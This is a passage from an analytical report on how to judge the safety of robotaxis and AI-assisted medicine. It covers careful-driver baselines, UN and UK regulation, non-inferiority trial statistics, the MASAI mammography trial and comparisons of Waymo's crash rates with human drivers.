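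These are good reasons not to use a crash rate as the entry test. They are less convincing for the years after launch, when the Act requires the transport secretary to report annually on how the fleet is doing. Anyone judging whether the fleet is as safe as careful drivers would seem to need some estimate of how often careful drivers crash. Under the draft principles, comparison data should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, which is a step towards such an estimate. The police may record that a driver in a crash was drunk, but a rate also requires the number of miles that sober, attentive people drive, which is much harder to find out.

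The consultation closed on 9 September, and the principles are still a draft. In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), ITS UK, an industry body for transport technology, supports them as a foundation for regulation.

### The UN regulation

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) describes two votes on identical rules. The countries voting under a 1958 agreement were unanimous, and a vehicle from one of them can be sold in the others without further checks. Thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, added the rules to a 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition. The forum's officials expect the rules to take effect in January 2027.

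Under the regulation, an automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but only "as a general concept". The regulation doesn't turn that driver into a single test. Notes from the forum's March session, collected with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), record a co-chair of the drafting group explaining that the rules rely less on strict pass/fail criteria than on three other things: the manufacturer's system for managing safety, its documented argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring once the vehicle is in use. (UNECE is the UN Economic Commission for Europe, which runs the forum.)

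Manufacturers will have a lot of freedom to choose which human driver they compare their cars with. Under a July 2026 amendment to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, they should explain how they determine and apply this baseline. They may use a model of a reference driver, a set of behaviours or a combination, and no approach is presumed better than the others. One company could use a model much like NIEON, while another could show that its car slows down near schools.

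This flexibility is sensible while nobody knows which method works best, but it creates a problem under mutual recognition, because a country could have to accept a car whose manufacturer chose a lenient reference driver and persuaded a foreign authority to agree. Britain has some protection because it applies its own authorisation test in addition to technical approval.

The guidance isn't final. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the working group planned to submit it to the forum in November 2026 for adoption in March 2027. Countries have also set up workshops on applying the two texts, now called UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The first workshop met in October. The US road safety agency is separately updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until at least July 2027.

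### A child runs out in Santa Monica

During morning drop-off on 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Cars were double-parked and a crossing guard was on duty. The child ran into the street from behind a parked SUV. The robotaxi braked before hitting the child, who had minor injuries and walked away.

The robotaxi probably did well compared with the average driver. An average crash rate can't be used to judge a single crash, which only adds one minor injury to the robotaxis' total. The comparison requires imagining ordinary drivers on the same street, some of them looking at their phones, and estimating how often they would have hit the child and how hard. Many of Waymo's defenders argued that a human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. Waymo made a similar argument and called the incident evidence of the "material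 safety benefit" of its system. Changing Lanes says the claim is almost certainly true.

Comparing Waymo's robotaxi with an always-attentive human driver gives a similar result, and this comparison is more convincing because it doesn't assume the human was distracted. Even a person watching the road reacts more slowly than the robotaxi's computer.

Using the careful and competent driver as the baseline, as Koopman favours, could reverse the verdict. Changing Lanes says that a careful person who saw the double-parked cars, the crossing guard and the children would have slowed down before anyone ran out. If the robotaxi didn't do that, its quick braking only made up for part of an earlier mistake. The never-at-fault baseline also depends on whether the robotaxi slowed down beforehand, because a driver who goes too fast for the conditions shares the blame even when a child runs out.

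I.e. the robotaxi's reactions may have been excellent and its driving still not good enough.

The obvious objection to the careful-driver baseline is that, in hindsight, someone can always say a careful driver would have gone slower, so no robotaxi could ever be cleared after a crash. Changing Lanes takes this objection seriously but rejects it in the Santa Monica case, because the warning signs were plain before the child appeared. Its greater concern is that if companies have to justify their speed after every serious crash, their explanations will become rules and grounds for lawsuits. Robotaxis might then avoid complicated streets, even those where they would be safer than the people driving there now.

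Its solution is to write down the obvious cases in advance. Robotaxis would have to drive with extra caution in places such as school zones during operating hours, active construction sites and the streets around a stadium before and after a match. Elsewhere, companies would disclose what the vehicle perceived and how it responded, and regulators would commit to not treating every bad outcome as proof of fault. This seems about right, because a regulator can check whether a car slows down outside a school without knowing anyone's crash rate, and the company knows the requirements before it sends the car out.

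### Judging one crash at a time

The public may not use any of these baselines. In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman predicts that people will look at each dramatic crash and ask whether they would have avoided it themselves. Most drivers think they are better than average, so they will tend to overestimate how well they would have done. Robotaxis also get almost no credit for the crashes they prevent. Koopman still considers a positive risk balance important, but only as "table stakes", a minimum requirement for a company to take part.

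Koopman's main example is a crash involving Cruise, a robotaxi company. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi ran the pedestrian over and stopped. It then set off again to pull over, dragging the pedestrian along underneath. Koopman lists five failures:

1. The robotaxi accelerated towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk.
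2. It didn't react to the first collision in the next lane.
3. It braked too late to avoid the pedestrian.
4. Neither it nor its support team called the emergency services, as far as anyone can tell.
5. It drove off with the pedestrian trapped underneath.

A human driver might have made any of the first four mistakes. The human driver in the next lane also made the first one, and an alert person could not have braked much sooner once the pedestrian landed in front of the car. But no reasonable person would forget having just run somebody over. The weakness of Britain's behaviour tests is that a driving examiner would be unlikely to test for this.

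Koopman's argument is plausible as a prediction about public opinion, but judging crash by crash would be a badly biased standard for regulators, because it only looks at the crashes robotaxis have. Suppose that in 1,000 dangerous situations human drivers would crash 40 times and robotaxis 10 times, with only 2 of those crashes in the same situations. A person would have avoided 8 of the 10 robotaxi crashes, so most of the headlines would make robotaxis look worse than people. Robotaxis would have crashed only a quarter as often, but the 38 human crashes they avoided would never make the news.

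Koopman imagines an extreme case in which robotaxis cut annual road deaths from 40,000 to 40, but all 40 are horrific and look like deliberate killings. Koopman allows that the benefit might still justify them. It surely would if the only alternative were 40,000 deaths. But each of the 40 would deserve an investigation, because a mistake no person would make may come from a software fault shared by the whole fleet.

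## Non-inferiority trials: showing that a replacement is not much worse

The council's relative standard, R_new ≤ R_old + m, compares two true risks. The council only has estimates of these risks, so it needs a rule for deciding when the estimates are good enough. Medical researchers have the same problem when a new treatment might replace an established one. They often use a *non-inferiority trial*, a randomised experiment designed to show that the new treatment isn't worse than the established one by more than a margin fixed in advance.

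### Why not use a placebo?

The simplest way to find out what a drug does is to compare it with a placebo, a dummy treatment. But if a drug that saves heart-attack patients already exists, giving half the patients in a trial a placebo instead would let some of them die. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) gives this ethical problem as the usual reason for choosing a non-inferiority trial. When patients risk only some discomfort, researchers can generally still use a placebo if the patients know what they are agreeing to.

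Researchers could also try to show that the new drug is more effective than the old one. Often nobody expects it to be, because its appeal is being cheaper, easier to take or less toxic.

An ordinary trial that finds no statistically significant difference between two treatments doesn't show that they are equally good, because it may have been too small to detect a difference. Suppose the old treatment fails in 5 of 50 patients and the new one in 8 of 50. The difference of 6 percentage points isn't statistically significant in a trial this small, and the data are compatible with anything from 7 points fewer failures on the new treatment to 19 points more. If the lack of a significant difference were enough to show that two treatments were equally good, a company could show this for almost any new drug by testing it on a handful of people.

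### The decision rule

A non-inferiority trial puts the burden of proof on the replacement. The researchers start by assuming that it is unacceptably worse, and then see whether the evidence is strong enough to reject that assumption. With R as the failure rate, the two hypotheses are:

- H₀: R_new − R_old ≥ m (the replacement is worse by at least the margin)
- H₁: R_new − R_old < m (it is worse by less than the margin, or no worse at all)

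The researchers then calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference, using a method whose intervals contain the true difference 95% of the time. The replacement passes if the end of the interval least favorable to it is below m. If the replacement were truly worse by exactly m, it would have a 2.5% chance of passing.

Suppose that in the trial the incumbent fails 10% of the time and the replacement 10.5%, and that the margin is 3 points. With n people in each group, the bad end of the interval is approximately

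(p_new − p_old) + 1.96 × √[p_new(1 − p_new)/n + p_old(1 − p_old)/n]

where p_new and p_old are the observed failure rates. With 1,000 people per group, the square root is 1.36 points, so the bad end is 0.5 + 1.96 × 1.36, or about 3.2 points, and the replacement fails the test. With 1,500 people, the square root falls to 1.11 points and the bad end to about 2.7, so the replacement passes.

The table adds the tiny trial from above and a very large one:

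| People per group | Incumbent fails | Replacement fails | 95% interval for the difference, in points | Result with a 3-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 16% | −7.1 to 19.1 | fail |
| 1,000 | 10% | 10.5% | −2.2 to 3.2 | fail |
| 1,500 | 10% | 10.5% | −1.7 to 2.7 | pass |
| 20,000 | 10% | 11% | 0.4 to 1.6 | pass |

The trial with 1,000 people leaves open whether the replacement is too dangerous. In the largest trial, the replacement passes even though the whole interval is above zero, which means it is almost certainly worse than the incumbent. The name "non-inferior" is therefore slightly misleading, because it means "not worse by more than m".

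Even with 1,500 people per group, a trial would pass only about 62% of the time if the true failure rates were 10% and 10.5%, because the observed rates vary by chance. For a 90% chance of passing, it would need about 3,100 people per group. Smaller margins require much larger trials. With a margin of 1 point, a trial would need about 28,000 people per group to pass, even if the observed rates were exactly 10% and 10.5%.

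### Where the margin comes from

The FDA guidance derives the margin in two steps. M1 is the incumbent's entire known effect compared with a placebo, so a replacement that lost all of it would be no better than the placebo. M2, which is usually smaller, is the largest part of that effect that doctors would accept losing.

Suppose older trials found that the incumbent lowers the failure rate by 10 points compared with a placebo, with a 95% interval of 6 to 14 points. The FDA would normally take the low end to be cautious, so M1 is 6 points. If doctors decide that the replacement must keep at least half of that effect, M2 is 3 points, the margin in the worked example. The trial with 1,500 people then also shows how the replacement would compare with a placebo, even though nobody in the trial received one. If the incumbent prevents at least 6 failures per 100 patients and the replacement allows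 at most 2.7 more than the incumbent, the replacement prevents at least 3.3.

The FDA used this method for reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. The incumbent was an older drug, streptokinase. Pooled placebo-controlled trials showed that streptokinase lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points. The lower limit of that estimate, 2.1 points, became M1. A new drug had to keep at least half of M1, so M2 was 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out a death rate that much higher than streptokinase's, and the FDA approved the drug.

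The guidance's reason for requiring a drug to keep half of the effect is partly practical, since trials that had to show it keeps 60% or more would be impractically large. This is a weak reason to tolerate extra deaths, although a stricter margin that no company could afford to test wouldn't help patients much either.

The FDA is stricter about M1 than about M2. If a trial can't rule out a loss of M1, there is no assurance that the drug works at all. Missing M2 by a little may be acceptable, for example if the trial was meant to rule out a loss of 50% of the effect but rules out only a loss of 52%. By that standard, the failed trial with 1,000 people misses M2 only slightly, because it rules out a loss of about 53%.

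This way of setting the margin is called the *fixed-margin method*. It is deliberately pessimistic, because it takes the bad end of the interval from the old trials and also the bad end from the new one. The alternative is the *synthesis method*, which combines the two sets of data and allows for the fact that both are unlikely to be so unlucky at once. The difference is in how they add up the uncertainty. If SE_H is the standard error of the incumbent's effect in the historical trials and SE_N that of the difference in the new trial, the methods in effect use:

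- fixed margin: SE_H + SE_N
- synthesis: √(SE_H² + SE_N²)

In the worked example with 1,500 people, SE_H is about 2.04 points and SE_N about 1.11. The replacement prevents an estimated 9.5 failures per 100 patients compared with a placebo. The lower limit on that estimate is 3.3 with the fixed-margin method and 4.9 with synthesis.

The choice of method can change the verdict. For the trial with 1,000 people, the synthesis method can test whether the replacement keeps half of the incumbent's effect. Half of the estimated effect is 5 points, and the replacement has lost an estimated 0.5, which leaves 4.5 points to spare. The standard error of the 4.5 points is √[(0.5 × 2.04)² + 1.36²], or 1.70 points. Since 4.5 is more than 1.96 × 1.70, the replacement passes, although it failed the fixed-margin test on the same data. The FDA recommends the fixed-margin method for M1 but accepts synthesis for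 M2, so this drug might have been approvable if its maker had chosen synthesis in advance.

### What the trial takes on trust

A trial with no placebo group can't show that the existing drug worked in that trial. If neither drug worked in these patients, both groups would do equally badly and the replacement would look non-inferior. The trial would lack *assay sensitivity*, the ability to detect a difference of a given size between treatments if there is one. For depression, pain and insomnia, even well-run trials often fail to distinguish an effective drug from a placebo, and the FDA warns that non-inferiority trials of such treatments may be uninformative. Similarly, a worse AI system could look non-inferior if a hospital compared it with the one it replaces on scans so easy that neither could miss a tumour.

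Using M1 also requires the *constancy assumption*, that the incumbent has the same effect now as when it was last measured. In the worked example, the incumbent once cut failures from 20% to 10%. Suppose nursing has since improved, so that only 12% of patients would now fail without any drug, while 10% still fail on the incumbent. The incumbent's effect has shrunk to 2 points. A replacement that is 2.5 points worse than the incumbent is now worse than no drug, but it could still pass a large enough trial with a margin of 3 points. The FDA gives the real example of ACE inhibitors for heart failure. They were shown to work in trials that took place before two other kinds of drug became standard, so nobody knows how much they add today.

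Stating the margin as a ratio can help when failure rates differ between populations. The guidance gives a hypothetical example of four studies in which the incumbent always cuts failures by a quarter. Where 80% of untreated patients fail, that is a reduction of 20 points, but where 20% fail, it is only 5. A margin of 20 points taken from the first population would be far too wide for the second, while a margin based on the ratio scales with the failure rate. Death rates after heart attacks were falling even in the placebo groups, so the FDA used ratios for later clot-dissolving drugs. The tenecteplase trial had to show that the drug's death rate was less than 1.14 times that of its comparator, alteplase. The upper limit for the ratio was 1.10, and the FDA approved the drug.

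The other danger is that carelessness can hide harm in a non-inferiority trial, whereas in an ordinary trial it usually hides the benefit the company wants to show. Suppose the replacement fails 14% of the time and the incumbent 10%, so the replacement should not pass a test with a 3-point margin. A careful trial with 5,000 people per group would find a difference of about 4 points, with a confidence interval from 2.7 to 5.3. But if the researchers lose touch with patients and record only half the failures in each group, they will see rates of 7% and 5%. The upper limit of the interval is then 2.9 points, which is below the margin, so the replacement passes.

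That mistake would not change the ratio, since 7/5 equals 14/10. But if half the people in each group got the other group's treatment, both groups would fail 12% of the time, and no statistical method that only compares the groups could recover the difference.

In ordinary trials, researchers guard against bias by analysing everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever treatment they actually got. The FDA warns that this can make a replacement look non-inferior when it isn't, because people who switch treatments make the two groups more alike. Dropping those people can introduce a different bias, since the ones who stick to a treatment may be healthier to begin with, so the best protection is to run the trial well.

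### Europe's draft rules

The FDA has not replaced its 2016 guidance. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is replacing its guidelines from 2000 and 2005, and took comments on a draft until the end of May 2026. That draft, *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), keeps most of the FDA's logic, including both statistical methods, but separates two aims that are easy to confuse: showing that a drug is better than a placebo would have been, and showing that it isn't much worse than the existing drug. The FDA's guidance is mainly about the first aim, and says that a drug can pass without being nearly as effective as the existing drug.

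People replacing a working system usually care how the new one compares with it. The EMA says that, for this purpose, requiring a new drug to keep some fraction of the old one's effect isn't enough. If the old drug cures 80% of patients who would otherwise die, a new drug that kept half its effect would cure only 40%, so 60% would die instead of 20%. The company has to explain why that particular loss would be acceptable to patients. If no trial of a feasible size could rule out an unacceptable loss, the company should admit this instead of picking a margin it can meet.

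The EMA also says the comparator should generally be the best available treatment. This gives some protection against bio-creep, the gradual decline that can occur when each replacement is slightly worse than the one before.

### Is any loss acceptable?

Silvio Garattini and Vittorio Bertele' argued in *The Lancet* in 2007 that non-inferiority trials are always unethical, because they ask patients to accept a possible loss with no prospect of a better result on the main outcome. In *How can non-inferiority studies with mortality end points be ethically justified?* (2025), Willems, Tan and colleagues agree that the usual name is too flattering and suggest "acceptable-inferiority trials". But they side with critics who replied that patients may reasonably accept a small loss of effectiveness in exchange for fewer side effects or lower costs.

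Willems and colleagues use the example of a trial in which some of them are involved. It tests whether certain heart patients can do without an implanted defibrillator, a device that shocks the heart out of a deadly rhythm. Most of these devices never deliver a needed shock, and implanting one can cause serious infections. They estimate that the no-implant strategy could still count as non-inferior if about 5.26% of patients without the device died each year, against 4.75% of patients with it. That would be about five extra deaths a year per thousand patients. Willems and colleagues think it patronising to assume, without asking patients, that none would accept this risk to avoid the implant. They want patients to help set the margin.

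Researchers rarely explain their margins. Willems and colleagues found that almost all the trial protocols they reviewed either copied the margin from earlier studies or gave no reason for it. They also cite a study of information leaflets for 50 antibiotic trials, in which patients thought that only 11 leaflets explained the trial's purpose and methodologists thought that only one did.

The trade-off argument also fails if the replacement has no compensating benefit. *Assessing the Justification, Funding, Success, and Survival Outcomes of Randomized Noninferiority Trials* examined 23 cancer-drug trials that measured survival and found that a substantial fraction offered patients none of four benefits that could justify the design. *Room for Improvement in Conducting and Reporting Non-Inferiority Randomized Controlled Trials* reports one possible reply, that a drug with no direct advantage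 may still be useful as a second option. That is true if some patients can't take the first drug, but it doesn't justify replacing the first drug for everyone.

Prescrire (2024), a French organisation that publishes independent drug reviews, wants the EMA to require at least two trials showing that a new drug is better than standard care. It would allow non-inferiority trials only as a rare exception, where robust data suggest that the drug is less toxic or more convenient. This would keep out pointless drugs, but it would also favour whatever is already in use, including its side effects and its manufacturer's profits. Willems and colleagues point out the same problem with margins that are too narrow. Prescrire's exception also doesn't cover treatments that are just as good but much cheaper, which could reach people who now get nothing.

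The FDA allows a wider margin when the new treatment has bigger advantages. The EMA draft doesn't let a company widen the margin for advantages it only expects, although regulators may consider them once the trial has demonstrated them. *Exploring different objectives in non-inferiority trials* (Tweed, Quartagno and colleagues, 2024) suggests a way around this disagreement, which is to base the margin on effectiveness alone if the new treatment is only meant to be another option, but to let it depend on the size of the other benefits if the treatment is meant to replace the old one. Researchers could agree beforehand how much loss of effectiveness each level of benefit would justify, measure the benefit in the trial, and set the final margin before they look at the effectiveness results. This seems fairer than either regulator's approach if the loss and the benefit can be put on the same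 scale, which Tweed and colleagues admit will often be hard.

Deciding how large a loss is acceptable is harder when the people who bear the loss aren't the ones who benefit. A patient who skips an implant takes the extra risk but also avoids the operation. If a hospital uses AI to save on staff, the hospital gets the savings while its patients bear the risk, so the hospital shouldn't decide alone how much loss to accept.

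### AI and the second radiologist

The main AI example is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, but breast radiologists are scarce. The trial tested whether AI could take over much of the second reader's work. It compared this arrangement with the full double-reading routine, which avoided the mistake of comparing an AI system with a single doctor.

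Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how the AI-supported routine worked:

1. An AI system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of the examinations at each score.
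2. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists had instructions to look at these marks only after reading the images themselves.
4. Women whose examinations were in the riskiest 1% were called back for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the trial isn't evidence about AI reading alone.

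The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The margin was 20%, so the researchers had to rule out a rate 1.2 times as high as with double reading, which they calculated would take 100,000 women. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an early safety check of the first 80,033 women. Screening had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, which suggested that detection hadn't fallen.

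Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, published the main result. The table combines it with the earlier figures from Hernström and colleagues:

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
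| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers than with double reading, with almost no increase in false alarms. The interval-cancer rate was 0.88 times the rate with double reading (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI-supported reading was non-inferior because the upper limit of 1.18 was below the margin of 1.20.

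The trial passed narrowly. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Two more in the AI group would have pushed the upper limit to about 1.21, and the trial would have failed. The result was this close because interval cancers are so rare that even a trial of 106,000 women gives only a rough estimate. The best estimate is 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance, so the trial doesn't show that AI reduces them.

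At the upper limit of 1.18, AI-supported reading would lead to about 3 extra interval cancers per 10,000 women screened. But it also saved radiologists almost half of their readings and found more cancers, so it looks like a good trade, especially where women would otherwise wait a long time for screening.

The extra cancers found by AI-supported screening are hard to interpret. There were 76 of them, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the other 65 or so would presumably either have been found at a later screening or never have caused any trouble. Women with the first kind benefited from earlier treatment, while for those with the second, treatment did more harm than good. It is fairly reassuring that most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and that there was no increase in the least aggressive kind of early, non-invasive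 cancer. The higher sensitivity is weaker evidence than it seems, because finding harmless cancers at screening also raises it.

MASAI largely avoided the problems that can make a non-inferiority trial misleading. It ran both routines side by side, so its result doesn't depend on assuming that double reading works as well as it used to. Because of software failures and repeat examinations, 368 women in the AI group had standard reading, but they were only 0.7% of the group, too few to make the two routines look much more alike. However, the radiologists knew which routine they were following, and this may have affected how carefully they read.

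The result is less certain to hold elsewhere. The trial used mammography machines from one manufacturer and 16 radiologists, nearly all of whom had more than five years of screening experience. A less experienced radiologist might rely too much on a low AI score. The AI has also changed since the trial, which tested version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers (44.5%, against 45.0%). It is probably at least as good overall, but a clinic that installs it is using a version that MASAI didn't test.

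## What crash records show about automated and human driving

The MASAI trial needed more than 100,000 women because interval cancers are rare, and fatal crashes are far rarer. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a robotaxi company can operate for years without learning whether its cars kill people more or less often than human drivers do.

### How many miles without a death?

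Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death. If its true death rate were λ per mile, the probability of such a clean record would be

e^(−λn)

To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, the fleet needs a record that would occur only 5% of the time at that rate. This means that λn must equal ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

n = 3/λ

By the statistical rule of three, cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is at most 1.09 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock reached the same figure in *Driving to Safety* (2016) and calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

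A fleet with one death could still pass the test, but it would need to drive about 435 million miles instead of 275 million. With two deaths, it would need to drive 578 million. Even a fleet with 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers would have a 45% chance of at least one death in its first 275 million miles.

The same rule gives much smaller distances for commoner events:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one |
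|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

These distances are minimums, because no real fleet will drive millions of miles without any crashes. Measuring a rate precisely takes even more driving. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate. Estimating the injury rate to the same precision would take 125 million miles.

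Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. At the time, Google's 55 test cars had covered 1.3 million miles in about six years. Waymo, which grew out of that project, now drives over 4 million miles a week, enough to cover 275 million miles in about 16 months. But it carries passengers on those drives, so the public takes the risk before the evidence is available.

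### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of average human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
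| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The method comes from peer-reviewed studies by Waymo's own researchers. The largest, published in 2025, covered 56.7 million driverless miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), that study found the largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Waymo still avoids the most injury crashes of this type, with 15 where human drivers would have had about 404. The reduction in rear-end crashes is much smaller, with 88 compared to an expected 169 for human drivers, and these now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

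Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re compared Waymo's cars with human drivers, using liability insurance claims from 25.3 million driverless miles. Other people bring these claims against a driver's insurer, so they partly reflect who was to blame. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage than human drivers, and 92% fewer for bodily injury. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

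The comparison with newer cars helps answer Koopman and Widen's worry about a risk subsidy, in which modern brakes make up for a bad computer driver. Judging by the figures, the newer human-driven cars had roughly 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average car, so modern equipment could explain only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used the crash reports that automated-vehicle companies must file with the federal government. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts, which human drivers rarely report. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted borderline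 cases as reportable and judged 78% of the crashes too minor to report to the police.

The comparison included 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. Its rate of crashes that injured someone was 81% lower. IIHS president David Harkey concludes in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

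### How to build a human baseline

All these results depend on how often human drivers crash, which is hard to find out. Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and official estimates of the miles people drive, and then have to make several choices.

The first choice in comparing crash rates is whether to count crashes or crashed vehicles. A collision between two cars is one crash but involves two crashed vehicles. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Waymo's rate counts its vehicles involved in crashes, so the human rate has to count vehicles too. Using the number of crashes instead understates the human rate by over 40%.

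Where people drive affects crash rates even more. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Crash rates also vary within a city, so Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It leaves out freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so its results don't show how safe its cars are on freeways.

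Nobody has matched the comparison by time of day, because the official mileage figures are yearly averages. Teoh and colleagues found that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Robotaxis may do more of their driving at night, when crash rates are higher, which would make the comparison unfair to Waymo. Waymo's cars might also do relatively badly in the dark, but nobody can tell without mileage by the hour.

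Even the yearly mileage is uncertain. In Phoenix the number of human crashes fell slightly between 2023 and 2024, but the crash rate rose by 22% because the official estimate of miles driven dropped by almost a fifth. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in reporting. The drop made little difference to their overall result.

Researchers also have to account for unreported crashes. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo therefore divides the recorded human rate by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. Without this correction, the human injury rate in Waymo's comparison would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. The correction is reasonable, but it relies on a national estimate that may not be accurate for particular cities.

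San Francisco shows how much these choices can matter. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and made no correction for unreported crashes. The table combines its figures with Waymo's:

| Injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's method | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% fewer |
| Waymo's method, without the correction for unreported crashes | 0.67 | 4.56 | 85% fewer |
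| Waymo's count of its own crashes, IIHS's human baseline | 0.67 | 1.27 | 47% fewer |
| IIHS's method for both | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% fewer |

The studies cover different periods, so the table is only a rough guide. In the third row, Waymo has a much lower injury rate even though the comparison is unfair to it. The row includes every reported injury from Waymo crashes but only police-reported injuries from human drivers' crashes, and it compares Waymo's driving on crowded streets with human driving across a much wider area.

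These comparisons don't include taxi and ride-hailing drivers, the baseline the city council would most like to use. Robotaxis compete first with these drivers, who may be better or worse than average. Waymo says that no public data cover their crashes and mileage across a wide range of outcomes. For similar reasons, the crash records can't provide a crash rate for careful, sober drivers.

### Can the figures be trusted?

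Much of the evidence comes from Waymo, which benefits from favorable results, and companies have withheld information about crashes before. In 2024 Cruise agreed to a consent order with NHTSA after failing to report fully on the crash in which its robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. But Waymo must by law report every crash that involves an alleged injury or an airbag deployment, and it publishes the federal report numbers so that outsiders can check its count. Insurers also have their own claims records.

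The mileage is harder to verify. Waymo publishes it voluntarily, and even IIHS had to rely on the company's figures. (Two of the IIHS researchers have also written a checklist for such studies with Waymo staff.) However, Waymo would have to be overstating its mileage by a factor of 5.6 for its injury rate to be as high as the human one, which seems very unlikely.

Another objection is that the software kept changing while the miles added up, so the record describes a mixture of cars, some of which no longer exist. Waymo replies that most of the miles are recent, and that splitting them by software version would leave too few crashes to analyse. The results have also been stable:

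| Total driverless miles | Fewer injury crashes | Fewer airbag crashes | Fewer serious or fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 82% | 83% | 92% |
| 220 million | 82% | 82% | 94% |
| 271 million | 82% | 82% | 95% |

Each total includes the earlier miles, which could hide a recent decline in safety. But if the first 220 million miles and the full 271 million both had 82% fewer injury crashes, the newest 51 million must have had roughly 80% to 85% fewer, so safety has not deteriorated much. This is good evidence about how Waymo develops its software, but it can't rule out a serious fault in the next update.

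Robotaxis also drive many miles with nobody inside to get hurt. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of Waymo's 64 reportable crashes involved an empty car, and that these crashes were less likely to injure anyone. This must explain some of the reduction in injuries. It can't explain the equally large reduction in airbag crashes, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

Robotaxis do add traffic when they drive without passengers. Waymo suggests that its service could increase the total number of crashes only if it increased overall driving by more than 80%. That figure understates Waymo's case, because with an injury-crash rate 5.6 times lower than the human one, robotaxis would have to drive more than 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes went up.

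### From dents to deaths

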